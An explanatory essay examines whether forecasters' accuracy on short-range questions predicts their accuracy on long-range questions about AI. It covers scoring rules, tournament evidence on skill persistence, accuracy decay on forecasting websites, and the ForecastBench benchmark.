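# Does short-range forecasting accuracy predict long-range accuracy on AI?

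## The question and the terms it depends on

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgement, rather than a statistical model, to assign probabilities to future events. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The people with the best scores now advise on matters far from the questions they were scored on, including what AI will do over the coming decades. Their scores come mostly from questions that closed within a year or two, and it does not follow that they would also be the most accurate on questions that take decades to close.

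The question matters in practice because AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions, disagree about the risk from AI. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. This was the largest gap between the two groups on any topic, measured in percentage points, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

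Forecasts about AI in 2100 can't be checked for decades. One way to choose between conflicting forecasts is to trust the people who have been right on questions that have already closed. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's researchers write that ideally one would use short-term forecasting ability to judge how reliable people's views of the far future are. Whether short-term accuracy justifies that trust is a question about evidence, and it is easy to answer a related question by mistake.

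### What counts as a forecast, and when it resolves

A probability forecast is a statement that will turn out true or false, with a probability between 0% and 100% attached. Luke Muehlhauser looked for old long-range forecasts to grade for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and found that many lacked either a clear statement or a probability. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) contrasts a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can mark right or wrong, with a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The second is hard to grade because it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Other forecasters were precise but gave no confidence, or gave it as "possibly" or "likely". Their accuracy is hard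 to judge without a number, because having half of one's predictions come true is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a poor one for someone who claimed 90%.

A resolved question is one whose outcome is known, so forecasts on it can be scored. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first accuracy results from the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. A forecaster's track record is the set of their scores on resolved questions, so it does not include their views about 2100.

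Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of it usually appear alongside forecasts of human-level AI and of extinction caused by AI. The term is vague, so a question about it needs a checkable criterion before it can resolve. One criterion, which the organisers used in a survey at the end of the 2022 tournament, is a year in which world economic output, after inflation, exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. Another option is to appoint a judge, as in the tournament's question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Both methods give a clear yes or no, though arguably to a slightly different question from the one people care about.

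The horizon of a forecast is the time from when someone makes it to when its question resolves. Here, a short horizon is up to three years, a medium horizon is three to ten years, and a long horizon is ten years or more. The ten-year threshold matches Muehlhauser's, but usage varies. He notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in his 2005 study of political experts, used "long-term" mostly for forecasts of three to five years, which are medium by this scale. A claim that somebody tested "long-term forecasting" may therefore refer to forecasts of only a few years.

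Long-range questions about whether something will happen by a deadline can also resolve Yes early, but they can resolve No only at the deadline. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large forecasting website, gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. If someone collects a hundred such questions with a 2040 deadline and grades the ones that have resolved by 2030, all of them will be Yeses, and a forecaster who gave high probabilities to everything will look very accurate. To deal with this, Metaculus averages scores over the whole planned life of a question, with a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close.

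### Two groups of forecasters

Superforecasters were originally the best-scoring 2% of participants in the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to lead. The word now covers generalists chosen for top scores in such tournaments. Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, as Muehlhauser points out, so superforecasters earned the title for skill at the shorter end of short-range forecasting.

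A domain expert works professionally on the subject being forecast. For AI, that means a machine-learning researcher or someone who studies AI policy or AI risk. People listen to domain experts for their knowledge of the subject and to superforecasters for their scored forecasts. Members of each group usually lack the other qualification, but one person can have both.

### Turning a forecast into a score

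The standard measure goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Glenn Brier was worried that forecasters would "hedge" against whatever system graded them, putting down what scored well in place of what they thought would happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove that temptation. For a yes-or-no question in its usual modern form, it is

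Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these numbers on a yes-or-no question. Some papers still use his scale, including *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024). For a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.3 on Brier's scale is 0.15 on the other.

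To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster truly believes an event has probability q but reports p. Their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster put on the correct answer, where higher is better. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, a person who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 under that rule, while a person who says 5% averages 0.80.

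The log score is the other common proper score. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. At 90%, the forecaster scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the event happens and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it does not. (Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so on that site higher is better.) The two scores agree about the middle of the range and part company at the edges:

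| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.908 |

In the last two rows, two people give an unlikely event probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same because both are close to the worst possible score. The second person's log score is much worse, and a forecast of 0% would have received an infinitely bad one. (Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.) If the event does not happen, the two people are nearly tied under either score. This matters for AI risk, where much of the disagreement is between small probabilities and even smaller ones. Brier scores on ordinary geopolitical questions provide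 very little information about who is good at telling 1% from 0.1%.

### Why the questions have to be the same

The term q(1 − q) in the formula above is the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true probability and reports it honestly. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Scores therefore depend on the questions as well as the forecaster, and someone who forecasts the weather may have better Brier scores than an equally or more skilled forecaster of revolutions.

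The problem remains when a question set mixes the two kinds of question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with fifty coin-toss questions and fifty questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers its score on the coin-toss questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.1. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, although most people would find what the first did much more impressive.

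Forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their average score by choosing well. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) contains a theorem showing that, to protect an average Brier score of p(1 − p), a forecaster should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. Someone with an average of 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, should therefore skip every question between 10% and 90%, a range that includes most of the questions people would want advice on.

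The usual remedy is to compare forecasters only with others who answered the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the question's mean Brier score from each person's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. One measure in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares a forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the eleven forecasts before it, each from a different person. The Metaculus "Peer score" is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

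All of these adjustments rank people fairly, but the adjusted scores don't measure how accurate the forecasts were in absolute terms. Someone who forecasts badly on a question still gets a good adjusted score if everyone else does worse. A study can therefore report how well people forecast without reporting how they rank against each other, or the reverse.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who argue about whether to trust superforecasters on AI tend to move between three claims:

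- (a) Long-range forecasts are accurate.
- (b) The forecasters who rank higher on short questions also rank higher on long ones.
- (c) Good short-range forecasters hold certain views about the far future, for instance that catastrophe from AI is unlikely.

An invented example shows how they differ. Ruth, Omar and Lise all answer the same hundred one-year questions and the same hundred twenty-year questions, and half of each set resolves Yes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each forecast is either 90% or 10%. On the one-year questions, Ruth is on the right side of 50% 89 times, Omar 83 times and Lise 76 times. The table shows the resulting Brier scores, then two ways the twenty-year questions might turn out. The last column gives each person's current forecast on a question that is still open.

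| Forecaster | One-year questions | Twenty-year questions, world 1 | Twenty-year questions, world 2 | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Omar | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 20% |
| Lise | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 60% |

In world 1, (b) is true and (a) is false. The forecasters rank in the same order as on the short questions, with Ruth first, Omar second and Lise third, but all three did worse than someone who said 50% every time. Ruth was on the right side 66 times out of 100, but she scored badly because she said 90% about things she got right only two times in three. If she had said 66% and 34% instead, she would have scored about 0.22. So in world 1 it would be reasonable to prefer Ruth's opinion to Lise's without taking Ruth's stated confidence at face value.

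In world 2, everyone forecasts twenty years ahead quite well, so (a) is true, but the order is reversed, and anybody who picked their adviser by the one-year scores picked the worst of the three. This could happen because the habits that help with forecasting next year's election, such as leaning towards no change, might hurt over a period in which things do change.

The last column is the same in both worlds. It shows that the better someone did on the one-year questions, the less likely they think transformative AI is. This is a pattern in people's opinions, and it would look the same whether or not long-range forecasts were accurate, and whether the ranking held or reversed. We would need to know what will happen by 2100, which nobody does, to tell from the column which of the three has better long-range judgement, so (c) is evidence for neither (a) nor (b).

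Ruth's 5% gives other people a reason to lower their own estimates only if (b), horizon transfer, holds. That means the ranking of forecasters on short-range questions has to carry over, at least partly, to long-range questions about AI. Without horizon transfer, "the best forecasters think the risk is low" is not a reason to lower an estimate, even though it sounds like a finding about the risk.

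## How well a forecaster's rank persists in short-range tournaments

There is good evidence that forecasters' rankings carry over from one set of short-range questions to the next. Most of it comes from tournaments funded since 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which sponsors research for the US intelligence agencies.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched the Good Judgment Project in 2011 to find out whether some people are naturally better than others at prediction, and whether people can improve. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock 2016), an article for managers, describes the project as one of five academic teams in an IARPA tournament that ran until 2015. More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions in the tournament. The questions were like those that agencies ask their own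 analysts, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone, and most forecasts looked only months ahead.

Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters in the tournament to different conditions to test how training, working in teams and "tracking" (grouping the best performers together) affected accuracy. After the first year, the project put its top 2%, the original superforecasters, in elite teams. These teams significantly outperformed every other group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

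Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters maintained their accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. A decline was expected, because people who rank at the top partly through luck should do less well the next time.

Forecasters' scores in one year correlated about 0.65 with their scores in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. These commonly cited round figures appear in *Superforecasting* (2015), a book for general readers by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. They support the claim that forecasting skill is real. If scores were pure luck, the correlation would be about zero, and only about 2% of superforecasters would reach the top 2% again.

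### How much of a score is luck

Psychologists who study tests treat a measured score as the sum of a lasting trait and an error:

score = skill + luck

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the skill part:

reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

If forecasters' skill stays the same and their luck in one year is unrelated to their luck in the next, the correlation between the two years' scores equals the reliability of a single year's scores. A correlation of 0.65 would then mean that about two thirds of the variation between forecasters in a single year reflects lasting differences and the rest is luck.

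Luck has a large effect on forecasting scores. Someone who correctly gives an event a 20% chance will still score poorly one time in five, when the event happens. With few questions, one surprise can determine the ranking. The forum post *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes a small question set in which a single question explained most of the variance in people's scores.

Regression to the mean follows from the same formula. The best guess for how far someone will be from the average next year is their distance from it this year multiplied by the reliability. With a reliability of 0.65, a person who finished two standard deviations better than average should expect to finish about 1.3 standard deviations better than average next time. This can happen even if their ability stays the same, because the first score included some good luck that will probably not repeat.

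If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. At a reliability of 0.65, they should average about 1.6 the following year, which is still better than roughly 94% of forecasters. But only about 27% of them should land in the top 2% again.

The reported figure is 70%, so the two numbers are inconsistent under the simple model. One possible reason is that superforecasters answered more questions than most participants, which would leave less luck in their scores than a correlation across the whole field suggests. Another is that the project made them better after choosing them. It gave them able teammates on elite teams, and the Association for Psychological Science notes that members were more likely than others to share news and ask each other questions. Mellers and colleagues (2015) list enriched environments and commitment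 alongside cognitive ability among their explanations for the superforecasters' performance, and they conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

So the retention figure mixes two effects. It shows that the project could select people and have them forecast very well the next year, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would have kept their rank if the project had left them alone. This matters when someone cites a superforecaster's record as a reason to trust their opinion on AI, because a superforecaster giving an opinion alone does not have the help of an elite team.

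### Past scores compared with test results

A later IARPA programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, allows a cleaner test of persistence. It began in 2017, and the organisers randomly assigned forecasters to three research groups at the start of each season, so no group could get ahead by recruiting better people. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed their own group's two seasons in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*.

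In the 2018 season, 326 volunteers who had made at least five forecasts worked on 188 questions, which lasted 68 days on average. The questions included who would win Mexico's presidential election and whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency before September. The 2019 season had 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 398 questions that lasted 87 days on average. The volunteers chose which questions to answer and averaged about 14 each. The paid workers answered about 55 each because they had to make at least five forecasts in every weekly session.

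To test whether skill lasted, the researchers split each season's questions into the half that resolved first and the half that resolved later, and scored each forecaster on both. They measured skill in three ways. The simplest averaged a person's accuracy after adjusting for question difficulty. The second also adjusted for how close to the resolution date each forecast came. The most elaborate used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate strong from weak performers. Scores on the two halves correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 for the volunteers and 0.54 to 0.66 for the paid workers.

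Much of the gap between the seasons may come from the number of questions each person answered. Luck averages out as questions accumulate, and a standard formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, says how fast. If one set of questions has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The paid workers answered almost four times as many questions as the volunteers. Putting r = 0.36 and k = 4 into the formula gives 0.69, a little above what the researchers observed. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in other ways and a few very active volunteers pull up the average of 14. Still, it shows that a correlation of 0.36 between two short records is compatible with fairly stable underlying skill.

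The study mainly aimed to compare past scores with other ways of spotting talent. Before forecasting, the volunteers spent about 51 minutes on 106 test items covering number puzzles, numeracy, word problems with tempting wrong answers, pattern completion, open-mindedness, enjoyment of hard thinking, and political knowledge. The 2019 battery had 36 items.

Together with age, gender and education, the tests explained about 14% of the differences in skill between forecasters in 2018 and 11% in 2019. Among the psychological measures, the intelligence tests predicted accuracy best. Past performance was a more useful predictor once 20 questions had resolved, and it kept improving as more did. A model that added past performance explained 57% of the differences with 80 resolved questions in 2018, and 53% with 200 in 2019.

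Those percentages describe how well the models fitted data they had already seen. The researchers also held back the last questions of each season, 64 in 2018 and 98 in 2019, and checked how well predictions made from the earlier questions matched people's accuracy on them:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with later accuracy, 2018 | Correlation with later accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
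| Past performance, simple score | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past performance, item response score | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Past performance, item response score, plus tests | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Adding the tests to the best measure of past performance did not improve predictions of later accuracy. The comparison slightly disadvantages the tests because several were unreliable. The shortened political knowledge quiz was so noisy in 2019 that its items were not consistent with each other. Still, a decent record of resolved questions is the best available guide to how someone will do on more questions of the same sort.

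When the researchers gave more weight to people with better past performance, the combined forecast became modestly more accurate. Its Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, improved from 0.271 to 0.238 in 2018 and from 0.339 to 0.324 in 2019. Selecting forecasters can improve accuracy more when organisers have many more people to choose from. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that small crowds of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger crowds of less selected ones.

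Past scores may not measure judgement alone. In the 2018 season, when fewer than 40 questions had resolved, the best predictor of later accuracy was the number of forecasts a person had made, ahead of the accuracy of those forecasts. Much of that came from people revising their answers to the same question. Regular updating helps on a question that is open for ten weeks, but it can't improve a forecast about 2100 that somebody wants to act on now.

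### Aldous's paradox

Even when the correlation across the whole field is moderate, it can be hard to tell who is best. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows this with a simulation. The simulated tournament has 100 yes-or-no questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points. Each contestant has a typical error. A contestant whose error is 0.1 gives a probability that is ten points too high or ten points too low, at random, on every question.

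The tournament is good at distinguishing the better of two forecasters. A contestant with an error of 0.05 beats one with an error of 0.10 about 77% of the time, and a contestant with an error of 0.10 beats one with an error of 0.20 about 92% of the time.

Aldous then entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The very best forecasters all report nearly the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Contestants with moderate errors give answers scattered around the truth. Most of them score worse as a result, but there are many of them, and a few score better because their errors happen to be in the direction of what occurred.

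In the simplest case, every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 25 in total, or 0.25 per question. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a tournament with hundreds of such people, some will beat the perfect forecaster by a comfortable margin. Aldous estimates a winning score of around 23.

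The result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous shifted the range of errors so that the best contestant was off by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, better forecasters became more likely to win. Even then, the winners and the top ten finishers were less concentrated among the very best forecasters than one might expect. He also lists reasons to distrust the model, including that its contestants make independent errors, while real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. He sets aside the question of what a "true probability" is for a one-off political event.

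Aldous applies the argument to the Good Judgment Project, whose designers assumed that a top finish was strong evidence of ability. He thinks this assumption "deserves some scrutiny". The project's later results partly address his doubt. If the top 2% had been mostly lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second year unless good teammates had made up nearly all the difference. The 2018 and 2019 correlations also show lasting differences between forecasters across a whole field.

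His model does show why it matters whether one is trusting a person or a group. Even if a fair number of the people in an elite group got there by luck, the group's average will still be well above the field's, because the luck largely cancels out. But the average doesn't help in choosing among the members. The median view of a hundred superforecasters is therefore more reliable than the view of whichever one finished first. The tournament data also can't show how the top few would rank in the long run, which would take far more than 100 questions.

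### Finding good forecasters sooner

Building a track record is slow because forecasters must wait for questions to resolve. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a Good Judgment participant in the newsletter Telling the Future, puts the requirement at about 100 separate questions, which took the project nine months. This fits Aldous's results, since 100 questions separate good forecasters from mediocre ones fairly well, even if they can't identify the single best.

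Researchers have tried several quicker ways to identify good forecasters. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) studies short cognitive tests that predict forecasting performance. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint, describes a one-hour test that is said to explain 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, which would be far more than the 11% to 14% explained by the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's tests. Because a test can't be expected to explain the part of the variance that comes from luck, a figure that high requires either very reliable accuracy scores or a correction for noise.

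Another shortcut is to score people against their peers' forecasts instead of against outcomes. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that chance in outcomes adds error to any measure of skill, and that comparing a forecast with the crowd's avoids both this error and the wait for outcomes. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, researchers chose small groups of people whose forecasts had been close to their peers', and these groups later came near the accuracy of much larger crowds. The newsletter post calls this kind of scoring almost as effective as scoring against outcomes. A related paper by Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, published in *Management Science* in 2025, is titled *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*.

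All of this shortens the time needed to find people who will do well in a tournament. It doesn't change what the tournament measures.

### The horizon stays the same

In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters answered new questions in their second year that again lasted weeks or months, so the correlation of 0.65 is between two sets of short questions. Himmelstein and colleagues also compared sets of short questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which they divided by resolution date rather than by how far ahead people were forecasting.

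Their more elaborate models allow a question to be harder when its resolution is further off, but they give each person one skill number that applies at every distance. A person who is unusually good three months out and ordinary one week out would get a number somewhere in between. Assuming that skill is the same at every distance is reasonable for ranking people within a season, but it means the models' results can't be evidence for that assumption.

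Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), who studied 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, argue that work on superforecasters has left out time. Researchers could use tournament data to test whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy by scoring the same people separately on forecasts made far from resolution and close to it, then correlating the two scores. But a tournament whose questions last a few months could only compare short horizons with slightly longer ones.

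Himmelstein and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold outside geopolitics, though they suspect past performance would be even more informative on subjects people know well.

According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the usual way to find elite forecasters is to recruit thousands of people, give them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. They add that this method does not suit questions that take many years to resolve. Selecting forecasters by their record on twenty-year questions would take twenty years.

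## Why a fall in accuracy is not a change in ranking

Forecasts usually become less accurate over longer time horizons, but that alone doesn't show whether the best short-range forecasters are also the best at long range. The ranking stays the same if everyone's scores worsen by the same amount, but it can reverse if the best short-range forecasters lose more accuracy than the others. The fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to justify ignoring superforecasters' views of the distant future, as some people conclude, or to show that the best forecasters are still the best guides available, as others reply.

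### Crossing curves

Suppose Forecaster A averages a Brier score of 0.05 on questions one year ahead, and that this worsens by 0.010 with each extra year. Forecaster B averages 0.08 at one year and worsens by 0.005 a year. At a distance of h years, their scores are

A = 0.05 + 0.010(h − 1)

B = 0.08 + 0.005(h − 1)

A starts 0.03 ahead, but the lead shrinks by 0.005 a year, so B catches up six years later, at year 7. The last column of the table shows what B's scores would be if B worsened as fast as A.

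| Years ahead | A | B | B, if B worsened as fast as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0.17 |

A tournament with questions of up to three years would rank A first whichever column is right for B, and it would show both forecasters getting less accurate on longer-range questions. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing how fast each forecaster's scores worsen. In the case where B later overtakes A, A's lead shrinks from 0.03 to 0.02 over the first three years, which is easy to miss when scores are noisy.

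The curves might cross if A and B rely on different skills. A may do well at one year by following the news closely and spotting events already under way, which helps much less at ten years. B may read less news but have a good sense of how often events of a given kind happen, which is about as useful at ten years as at one. The curves could also spread apart, if whatever makes A good at one year matters even more at ten.

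The straight lines can't continue indefinitely. By year 25, A would score 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. A forecaster who knows nothing specific about a question can still use the rate at which similar questions resolve Yes. If that rate is 10%, answering 10% every time scores 0.09 on average. As forecasters' specific knowledge runs out, their scores should level off near the same value and the gaps between them should shrink. Their ranking might stay the same while the differences become too small to matter.

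Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from an unpublished Good Judgment Project report that gives a little evidence on how the gap between two groups changes as forecasts look further ahead. Just before questions closed, ordinary forecasters and superforecasters were both almost always right. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as at 125 days.

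So the gap widened over the first year, whereas a change in ranking would require it to close. But these are averages for two groups, and the superforecasters had the help of elite teams. The far end of the chart also can't have drawn on many questions, since questions in the project's public data were open for 112 days on average, with a median of 83, according to Schuler and colleagues. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" beyond a year, but says we can't know.

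### Accuracy decay on forecasting websites

The hobbyist websites PredictionBook and Metaculus have data on somewhat longer horizons. PredictionBook opened in 2008 and lets anyone post a question or judge its outcome. Metaculus opened in 2015 and has stricter rules, with staff and moderators deciding how questions resolve.

Charles Dillon (2021), in an analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, grouped 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 users according to the time between forecast and resolution. For each group, he calculated the average score and what it would have been if the forecasters had been perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they gave a 30% chance happened 30% of the time. The last column below is the difference between the two.

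| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

Forecasts of more than five years had the best Brier scores, apparently because people gave more extreme probabilities on the longer questions (see the last two columns). More extreme probabilities lower the Brier score of anyone who is well calibrated. The part of the score that comes from poor calibration hardly changed. Dillon suspects that people ask different kinds of question about the distant future. He also checked whether more experienced users had made the long-range forecasts, and found no meaningful difference in experience.

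Dillon did find one error that grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Events happened less often than people expected. He fitted a correction to half of the data, using only people with at least 25 forecasts. It turns a 50% forecast into about 45% for events less than a year ahead, and into about 32% for events more than five years ahead. Dillon treats these numbers as rough, and the corrected long-range forecasts were still not very well calibrated when he tested them on the other half. But they give some reason to think that leaning towards "no change" helps at long range too, at least on the questions that hobbyists like to ask.

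On Metaculus, Dillon could only use the "community prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Its Brier score was 0.151 for forecasts made less than a year before resolution, 0.167 for one to two years, and 0.169 for more than two years. The two longer ranges are taken from his charts, and his table labels them differently. The decline in accuracy is small and, again, partly reflects which questions were open for that long.

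### Why accuracy can look flat and still fall

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2020), in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, analysed the same two sites and separated three comparisons that are easy to confuse:

- Pooling all forecasts, those made further from resolution did slightly worse on Metaculus and slightly better on PredictionBook. The relationship was very weak on both.
- Comparing whole questions, those that stayed open longer got slightly better scores on PredictionBook. On Metaculus there was no reliable relationship.
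- Comparing forecasts on the same question, those made closer to resolution were generally more accurate on both sites.

Only the last comparison holds the question fixed, so it is the best guide to accuracy decay. The others mix the effect of distance with differences between questions, which can hide the decay. For example, suppose a website has equal numbers of election questions and constitutional questions, such as whether a country will abolish its monarchy. The election questions are open for a year and are hard. The constitutional questions are open for five years and are easy because the answer is nearly always No.

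| Time before resolution | Election questions | Constitutional questions | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| One year | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.135 |
| Five years | not yet open | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Within each kind of question, forecasts get less accurate as the range increases. But average accuracy across all forecasts improves between one year and five, because by then only the easy questions are left. Dillon and niplav both think this effect, known as Simpson's paradox, explains the PredictionBook results.

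Even within a question, it is hard to say how fast accuracy falls. Straight lines fitted to niplav's data implied impossible Brier scores, above 1, for forecasts more than a year ahead. niplav then fitted curves that level off at 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, to estimate when forecasts become about as bad as chance. For all forecasts pooled, the estimates ranged from about a day to 18 years, depending on the site and the type of curve. When niplav fitted one type of curve to each question separately, the average estimate was more than 10²⁰ years, because a few curves were nearly flat. These estimates are too unreliable to use for predicting accuracy in 2100.

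The data also fall well short of long horizons. In niplav's data, the longest PredictionBook forecast ran for just over ten years (3,730 days) and the longest Metaculus forecast for just under four (1,387 days). Fewer than a quarter of the questions on the two sites were open for more than a year. Only 3% of the forecasts in Dillon's PredictionBook data were for more than five years ahead. A forum post, *exploring metaculus community predictions*, counted only eight Metaculus questions with a scorable forecast made five years before resolution.

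None of this tests whether the ranking of forecasters persists. The Metaculus data that Dillon and niplav used contain no individual forecasts, so they don't allow a comparison between forecasters. PredictionBook publishes individual forecasts, and Dillon found that people who had made more than 100 averaged 0.153, while those who had made only one averaged 0.245. That comparison pools all horizons and groups people by experience, not past accuracy. For forecasts more than a year ahead, he reports only calibration by level of experience. People with four or fewer forecasts were particularly unreliable when they gave probabilities above 60%, but every group overestimated how often things would happen.

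Dillon says it is important to find out how closely short-range and long-range skill are related. Until someone does, he thinks people will probably have to treat good short-range calibration as some evidence of long-range skill, because most forecasters can make few independent long-range forecasts in a lifetime.

### Asking the same question at several distances

A better design would give the same people the same questions with several resolution dates. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing AI systems with human forecasters, does something close to this. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and forecasters give one probability for each. Its "dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as the number of protests in a country or the price of a share. For each dataset question, forecasters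 give a probability for each of eight resolution dates: 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after the forecast.

Holding the question fixed avoids the problem with the website data. In the example above, this would be like opening the election and constitutional questions for the same eight periods. Five of those periods last a year or less, and the others last three, five and ten years. Only the ten-year period counts as a long horizon.

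In mid-2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered a set of 200 questions. The superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096 for their median forecast against 0.121 for the public's. The main results combine the 7-, 30-, 90- and 180-day forecasts, so they show which group was better over the first six months but don't show whether the gap grew or shrank at longer horizons. The same people also made forecasts for three, five and ten years ahead. When these resolve in 2027, 2029 and 2034, they will directly test whether the superforecasters' lead lasts.

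It will test two groups more than individuals, because each superforecaster began with only 20 randomly chosen questions, and then everyone could see the others' forecasts and revise their own. The questions are also of a particular kind, such as whether the Cleveland Fed's estimate of 30-year expected inflation will be higher in a year than it is now. Someone could be very good at judging whether a data series will rise over ten years but have no special insight into whether a new technology will transform society.

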